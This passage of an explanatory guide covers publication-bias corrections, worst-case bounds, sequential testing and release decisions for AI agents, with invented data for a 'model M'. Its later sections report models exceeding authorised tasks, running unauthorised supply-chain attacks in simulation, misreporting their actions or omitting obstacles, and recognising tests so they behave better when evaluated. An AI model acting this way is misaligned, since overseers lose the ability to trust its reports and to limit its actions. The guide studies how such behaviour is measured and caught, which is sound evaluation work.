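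Correction methods can disagree on real data. Bartoš and Schimmack also reanalysed 37 trials that tried to change people's behaviour by showing them how they compared with others. The original review had found a small benefit of 0.17, and Egger's test gave p = 0.640. RoBMA estimated −0.008, because the number of published results dropped sharply where the effects changed from benefits to harms. The simple step-weight model missed this drop because its step was in the wrong place, and PET missed it too. Nobody knows the true effect, so the example shows how much the choice of model matters but not which answer is right.

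Comparing reviews with new experiments suggests how large the bias can be. Kvarven (2019) examined 15 psychology reviews on topics that several laboratories later tested in preregistered studies. On average, the effects in the reviews were almost three times as large as those in the preregistered studies, and 12 of the 15 differed significantly.

### Worst-case bounds without a specific rule

Copas and Jackson took a different route in 2004. They asked how large the bias could be under any publication rule that makes precise studies at least as likely to appear as imprecise ones. If σᵢ combines a study's chance error with the spread of true rates, and q is the share of all studies that were published, then

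largest bias = [Σ(1/σᵢ) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)] × h(q).

Here h(q) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off a share q of its area, divided by q. h(q) is 0.64 when 60% of studies appear and 1.27 when 25% do.

In the invented data, three of five tests were published. If the true rates don't differ between tests, the largest bias is 3.4 percentage points, so the average could be as low as 85.6%. If the true rates typically vary by 7 points, the largest bias is 5.8 points, and the average could be as low as about 83%. If only a quarter of all tests had been published, the lower limits under the same two assumptions would be about 82% and 78%.

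These limits are far above the 44.5% calculated at the start because they rest on stronger assumptions. The simple bound allows any result for Tests D and E, while the Copas-Jackson bound assumes that their results come from the same bell curve as the published ones and that the analyst knows its width. The Copas-Jackson bound also accounts only for selective publication, so chance error is additional.

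The assumption about precise studies can fail in the situation that worries a buyer, because a larger test can be less likely to be published than a smaller one. If a model's true rate is 70% and evaluators publish only results of at least 80%, a test of 20 runs has a 24% chance of being published, but a test of 320 runs has almost none.

*Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows this weakness in theory and in simulations. It presents a wider bound that also allows publication to depend on statistical significance. A computer searches for the publication rule that produces the largest bias, using a million simulated results for each study. In most of the paper's simulations, the new range was one to three times as wide as the Copas-Jackson range. In a review of 14 trials on premature infants, several ordinary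 selection models gave corrections beyond the Copas-Jackson limit, but nearly all stayed within the wider one. Hu and colleagues have not yet worked out how to include chance error in the new bound.

None of these worst-case methods seems to have a version that uses exact binomial probabilities. Hu, Zhou and Hattori's 2024 method uses exact binomial probabilities but assumes a particular publication curve. The 2025 bound does not assume one, but it relies on normal approximations. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024), which adapts the Copas-Jackson approach to medical tests, also relies on them. The bounds are therefore only rough when reports are small and pass rates are near 100%.

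### Three, ten or thirty reports

No method has an exact minimum number of reports. The Cochrane handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, advises against testing a funnel plot for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies. Hu and colleagues say that most methods that estimate the publication rule need many studies, whereas methods that assume a rule and vary it can work with few. The table applies this guidance and the test results above to pass rates.

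| Method | 3 reports | 10 reports | 30 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds and tipping points | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| Best-of-several correction | Usable if the number of tries is known | Same | Same |
| Weighting by publication chance | Only if some unfavourable results appeared | Usable with several assumed ratios | Usable, ideally with a ratio measured by reruns |
| Assumed publication rule with binomial counts | Usable as a "what if" | Usable under several rules | Usable under several rules |
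| Copas-Jackson and wider bounds | Very rough | Rough | Usable, with chance error added |
| Trim-and-fill | No | No | No |
| PET-PEESE and Egger's test | No | No | Only with the number of runs in place of the standard error |
| Step-weight or Copas model with an estimated rule | No | Rarely | Only with many results on both sides of the threshold |
| RoBMA | The prior decides | The prior matters greatly | Usable after adaptation, under several priors |

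Thirty reports are still not many, as the 37 behaviour trials show. We can learn more about selection from ten reports that include four unfavourable results than from thirty that are all favourable.

For model M, the company can use the tipping point of 71 and calculate the estimate under a few assumed publication rules. Fitting a more elaborate statistical model to three reports would add nothing, but a reply from the evaluators who ran Tests D and E could settle whether the estimate should be closer to 89% or 82%.

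## Judge whether the estimate can guide testing or release

An estimate that is too uncertain to justify a release may still show which test to run next. The company considering model M can use its estimate for three decisions:

| Decision | What the company should look at | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next test | The whole interval | It contains the required 80% |
| Reject the release | The upper end | It is below 80% |
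| Approve the release | The lower end | It is at least 80% |

Approving a model should usually require stronger evidence than rejecting one, because a wrong approval can harm customers before anyone notices, while a wrong rejection delays a useful product until someone runs a better test. A company might therefore reject a model based on an 80% interval but require a 95% interval to approve one.

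Selective reporting also affects rejection and approval differently. If evaluators published only favourable results and the upper end of the estimate is still below 80%, the full record would probably look even worse, so the company can reject the model with some confidence. An approval based on such a record could easily be wrong.

The analyses in the previous two sections gave these ranges for model M:

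| Method (invented data) | Range |
|---|---|
| Simple pooling of the three reports | 81% to 94% |
| Allowing for differences between reports, wide prior | 72% to 94% |
| Assuming evaluators withheld Tests D and E because both were below 80% | 76% to 87% |
| Allowing any result in Tests D and E, without chance error | 44.5% to 96% |

The upper end of every range is above 80%, so the company has no grounds to reject the model. Only simple pooling puts the lower end above 80%, and it assumes that the true rate is the same across reports and that nobody withheld results selectively. The company should get the missing results or run new tests before it approves the model.

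### Compare a missing count, a missing test and new runs

Report C's joint count is the easiest figure to request because the evaluators probably have it in their records, but it can change the total by only three joint passes. At best, it would raise the lower end of the interval from 75% to 78%, assuming a correlation of 0.05 within reports, which gives an effective sample size of 35.

Tests D and E could matter much more. Using Report C's lowest count, the overall pass rate falls below the required 80% if D and E together contain fewer than 71 joint passes. If both had pass rates of 90%, the company would have a larger sample and less reason to suspect selective reporting.

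The value of 100 more runs depends on where they come from. The table uses an assumed joint-pass rate of 90% for these runs and an assumed count of 44 joint passes for Report C.

| Source of the extra 100 runs (invented data) | Effective sample size | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No extra runs | 35 | 75% to 96% |
| One outside evaluator | 45 | 77% to 96% |
| Tests D and E | 63 | 80% to 95% |
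| Ten outside evaluators with 10 runs each | 93 | 82% to 94% |
| The company's own requests, analysed alone | 100 | 83% to 94% |

One large outside test adds little because runs within one report are related. The company's own test is the most useful because a random sample of its requests measures the rate in the setting it cares about. Running that test also makes the doubts about Tests D and E much less important.

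Before testing, the company should work out how likely a good model is to qualify. With 100 independent runs, a model needs at least 88 joint passes for its 95% Wilson interval to lie entirely above 80%. A model with a true rate of 89% would get that many only 70% of the time. With 200 runs, it would need at least 172 and would get them about 92% of the time. A model with a true rate of 82% would need about 1,540 runs to have a 50% chance of qualifying.

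### Set the threshold from the costs of the two errors

The 95% in these intervals is only a convention. Kaur instead derives the standard of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe) / P(safe) ≤ 1/L.

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe, given all the evidence. These equal the prior odds O₀, which describe what the company believed before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ, which shows how much more probable the result is for an unsafe model than for a safe one. The test must therefore bring Λ down to

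τ = 1/(L × O₀).

Model M can be considered "unsafe" if its joint pass rate in the company's own setting is below 80%. If a needless delay costs $100,000 and a bad release costs $1 million, L is 10. The company should then release the model only if the probability that the rate is below 80% is at most 1/11, or 9.1%.

In the Bayesian model of the three reports, the probability of an inadequate rate is 9% with the narrow prior and 13% with the wide one. With the narrow prior, the company could just justify a release. With the wide prior, releasing has an expected cost of 13% × $1 million = $130,000, while delaying has an expected cost of 87% × $100,000 = $87,000. Learning the true rate would let the company avoid both mistakes, so it would be worth up to $87,000. Both probabilities omit Tests D and E. If the evaluators withheld those results because they were below 80%, the probability of an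 inadequate rate rises to roughly a quarter.

### How many clean runs a release claim needs

The same reasoning gives the number of runs needed to rule out a serious failure, such as deleting a record without consent. If p_u is an unacceptable failure rate and p_s an acceptable one, a test with no failures reaches the standard τ when

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)].

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 1/100, and the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall a hundredfold. The table shows how many clean runs this standard and two weaker ones require.

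| Unacceptable rate | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight safety test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. It can meet the strictest standard for a 1% failure rate but only the weakest standard for a 0.1% rate.

These numbers hold only if the runs are independent, the grader catches every failure, and the model has one of exactly two failure rates, although real models could have any rate. The number of clean runs required also depends heavily on how far apart the two rates are. For an unacceptable rate of 1%, the hundredfold standard requires 459 clean runs if a safe model never fails, but about 4,560 if a safe model fails 0.9% of the time.

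The number of clean runs needed also depends on the prior. A company that starts with only a 10% probability that the model is unsafe needs 478 clean runs instead of 915. Because it could choose that prior just to get approval, it should write down the prior and the costs before it sees the results.

Even an acceptable model will rarely pass the test. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 1% chance of completing 915 runs without a failure. The test plan should therefore include what to do after a failure. Each failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, because a failure is twice as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%. With one failure, the test needs 1,053 runs in total. If the evaluator keeps testing until the evidence reaches the hundredfold standard, an acceptable model will need about 3,000 runs on average.

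For the same reason, a single failure is not always grounds for rejection. If a 520-run test compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would typically produce about five. If the test compares 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure is evidence for the higher rate, and by Kaur's measure it provides 1.7 times as much evidence as no failures would.

Making a test better at distinguishing unsafe models from safe ones can help more than making it longer. Suppose a skilled attacker's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Each failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so three independent failures exceed the hundredfold standard. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models, it takes 12 failures. Evaluators can measure the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a reference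 model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report this rate.

### Conclude that a dangerous ability is absent

A test for a dangerous ability should start from the assumption that the model has it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided test. The starting hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at least p₀, a safety limit. Evaluators may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if they observe so few successes that the result would be improbable at a rate of p₀.

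Showing that a model's success rate is below 1%, with a 5% chance of error, requires no successes in 299 attempts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited claims of absence came from tests too small to support them.

Evaluators can save runs with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every attempt. The same method works for a joint pass rate. Suppose the company wants to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 90%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. It can proceed as follows:

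1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each joint pass, multiply the ratio by 0.8/0.9. After any other run, multiply it by 0.2/0.1.
3. Approve the model if the ratio falls to 1/19, and reject it if the ratio reaches 19. Otherwise, make another run.

Twenty-five joint passes in a row would be enough for approval, and five failures in a row for rejection. If the true rate is 90%, this test takes about 75 runs on average, compared with about 130 for a fixed-length test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction, with up to 40% fewer trials on average when a dangerous capability is absent.

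The evaluator must choose the stopping rule in advance. Someone who plans a fixed number of runs and then adds more until the result looks convincing will make too many false claims. Checking a fixed-size test with a 5% false-positive rate at five equally spaced points raises that rate to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) warns about this mistake in comparisons of robot-control programs, where researchers may be able to run only 10 or 50 trials. It proposes a sequential test for such small samples.

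Testing more abilities also raises the chance of missing a dangerous one. If a model has ten dangerous abilities and each test has a 5% chance of missing one, independent tests will miss at least one about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the ten tests, leaving 0.5% for each. With a limit of 1%, each test then needs 528 clean attempts instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes's method, which ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. On its own, Simes's test shows only that at least one of the ten abilities is below its limit.

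A company needs to correct for multiple testing if it wants to publish ten separate claims that an ability is absent, but not if it only wants to approve a model when all ten tests show absence. If the model has even one of the abilities, the test for that ability will block the release at least 95% of the time. The drawback is that a safe model may easily fail one of the ten tests by chance.

### Count the uses as well as the runs

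Repeated use makes a rare failure likely. At a failure rate of 1% per run, the chance of at least one failure in 300 independent runs is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the expected number of failures is three. At 0.1%, that chance reaches about 95% after 3,000 runs.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 test runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A clean test therefore rules out only failures that would probably have appeared within the same number of uses. If the company expects 100,000 customer requests a year, 300 clean runs equal little more than one day of use.

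Suppose a company runs the model 100,000 times a year and wants at most a 5% chance of any unauthorised deletion in that time. The failure rate would have to be about one in 1.95 million, and showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 5.8 million clean runs. It would be far cheaper to make the software block every deletion until the customer confirms it.

Failures in real use may not be independent. If the agent deletes the wrong record only when two customers share a name, a company with few duplicate names may never see a failure, while one with many may see several a week. The average failure rate across companies can be the same as if failures were independent, but it would be of little use to either company.

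A joint pass rate alone is also not enough to decide a release, because it doesn't show how serious the failures are. A model can meet the 80% requirement whether its other runs end with a harmless request for clarification or with a deleted account. Report C found three safety failures in 50 runs, and at that rate 300 requests would produce about 18. The company needs a separate limit for violations it considers serious.

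### What no interval covers

Every interval depends on the assumption that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real conversations. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

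In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski show that evaluators can use a limited set of tests to draw conclusions about average performance in several environments if the environments overlap enough. The number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ. Tests that look only at a model's answers cannot in general guarantee that a rule holds in every case. For a rule such as "Never delete a record without consent", passing runs can show that violations are uncommon but not that they are impossible.

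Evaluators often cannot directly test the real harm a dangerous ability could cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a bioweapon. Evaluators can't check whether an amateur could build one with a model's help, so they can instead test whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that a successful attempt proves a model can do something under the test conditions, but a failed attempt does not show the most it could do elsewhere.

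A model's abilities can also change after release, when people give it new tools or better instructions, so *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin between what a model can do in tests and what would be dangerous. GPT-2, a 2019 model, easily meets that standard. The standard is harder to meet as models improve, because a model that can do half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Changes to safeguards also require a new test. If the company removes the confirmation step from model M's software, the old results no longer describe the system it is using.

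Two tests can rank the same two models in opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right because the tasks were different, so a company whose work resembles neither test would still not know which model is more likely to exceed its authority.

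Some models also appear to recognise tests. If a model fails 1% of the time in real use but recognises 90% of test runs and behaves well in those, it will fail only 0.1% of the time in testing. It then has a 40% chance of completing 915 test runs without a failure, compared with about 0.01% if it could not recognise tests. If the model recognises the whole test from its setup, extra runs of the same kind provide almost no new information about its behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators can instead make tests more realistic and monitor the model after release.

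### OpenAI's release rules

OpenAI's current rules rely on experts to judge a model's abilities and safeguards together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, employee use and public release. A model needs a safety review to advance, and at each stage OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. The company may also involve an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

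A model that reaches a danger threshold can still be released. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI had already begun rewriting that framework in August (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

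OpenAI is also moving towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a long-term goal. The company has since proposed common industry standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of ability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

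The word "sufficient" lets reviewers consider evidence that a single pass rate would miss. But outsiders can't easily check the decision unless the developer publishes the results and explains what would have changed it.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

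Mint reports that OpenAI's new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A more persistent agent may complete more tasks but also break more rules, so its completion rate could rise while its joint pass rate falls.

Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Without the number of runs and the size of the differences, nobody outside the company can calculate an interval for those differences. Comparing versions can take a lot of data when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

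OpenAI didn't need such precision to justify waiting. It still had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so the main downside was a later release. Evidence that the new model was worse on a property OpenAI considered essential was a reasonable basis for holding it back.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests.

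Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1, the shelved model, fell short. Comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 does not show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1, so we cannot conclude that OpenAI released the same fault two months later. We also cannot conclude that the joint pass rate rose just because the work score was higher and the safety scores were similar.

Outside evaluators may soon provide better evidence. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That condition addresses selective reporting, although the removed information could include some of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they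 fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

### Decide on imperfect evidence

A manager could object that no company ever has complete evidence. Customers are waiting, the current system also makes mistakes, and refusing to decide means keeping that system. Kaur similarly argues, against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, that even a modest test can rule out common failures.

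The objection is sound, and the cost rule already accounts for it. The rule requires only that the probability of a bad release be low enough given the damage that release could do. If the present system harms customers, delay does more harm, so the company can accept weaker evidence.

The company can also limit the harm from a bad release. Suppose it starts with a small trial in which an employee must approve every change to a customer's record. If this reduces L from 10 to 3, the company can accept a probability of up to 25% that model M's true rate is below 80%. The estimates of 9% and 13% would then support the trial. If evaluators withheld Tests D and E because of poor results, the decision would be close, so the company should still ask for those results before starting the trial.

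The company can get the missing evidence from the trial by taking a random sample of 200 requests and recording all four outcomes. Employees may block an action but should not help the agent, and a blocked violation still counts as a failure. The company can approve wider use if at least 172 of the 200 runs are joint passes and none involves a serious violation. It should keep the confirmation step for deletions, because even 200 runs without an unauthorised deletion would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%.
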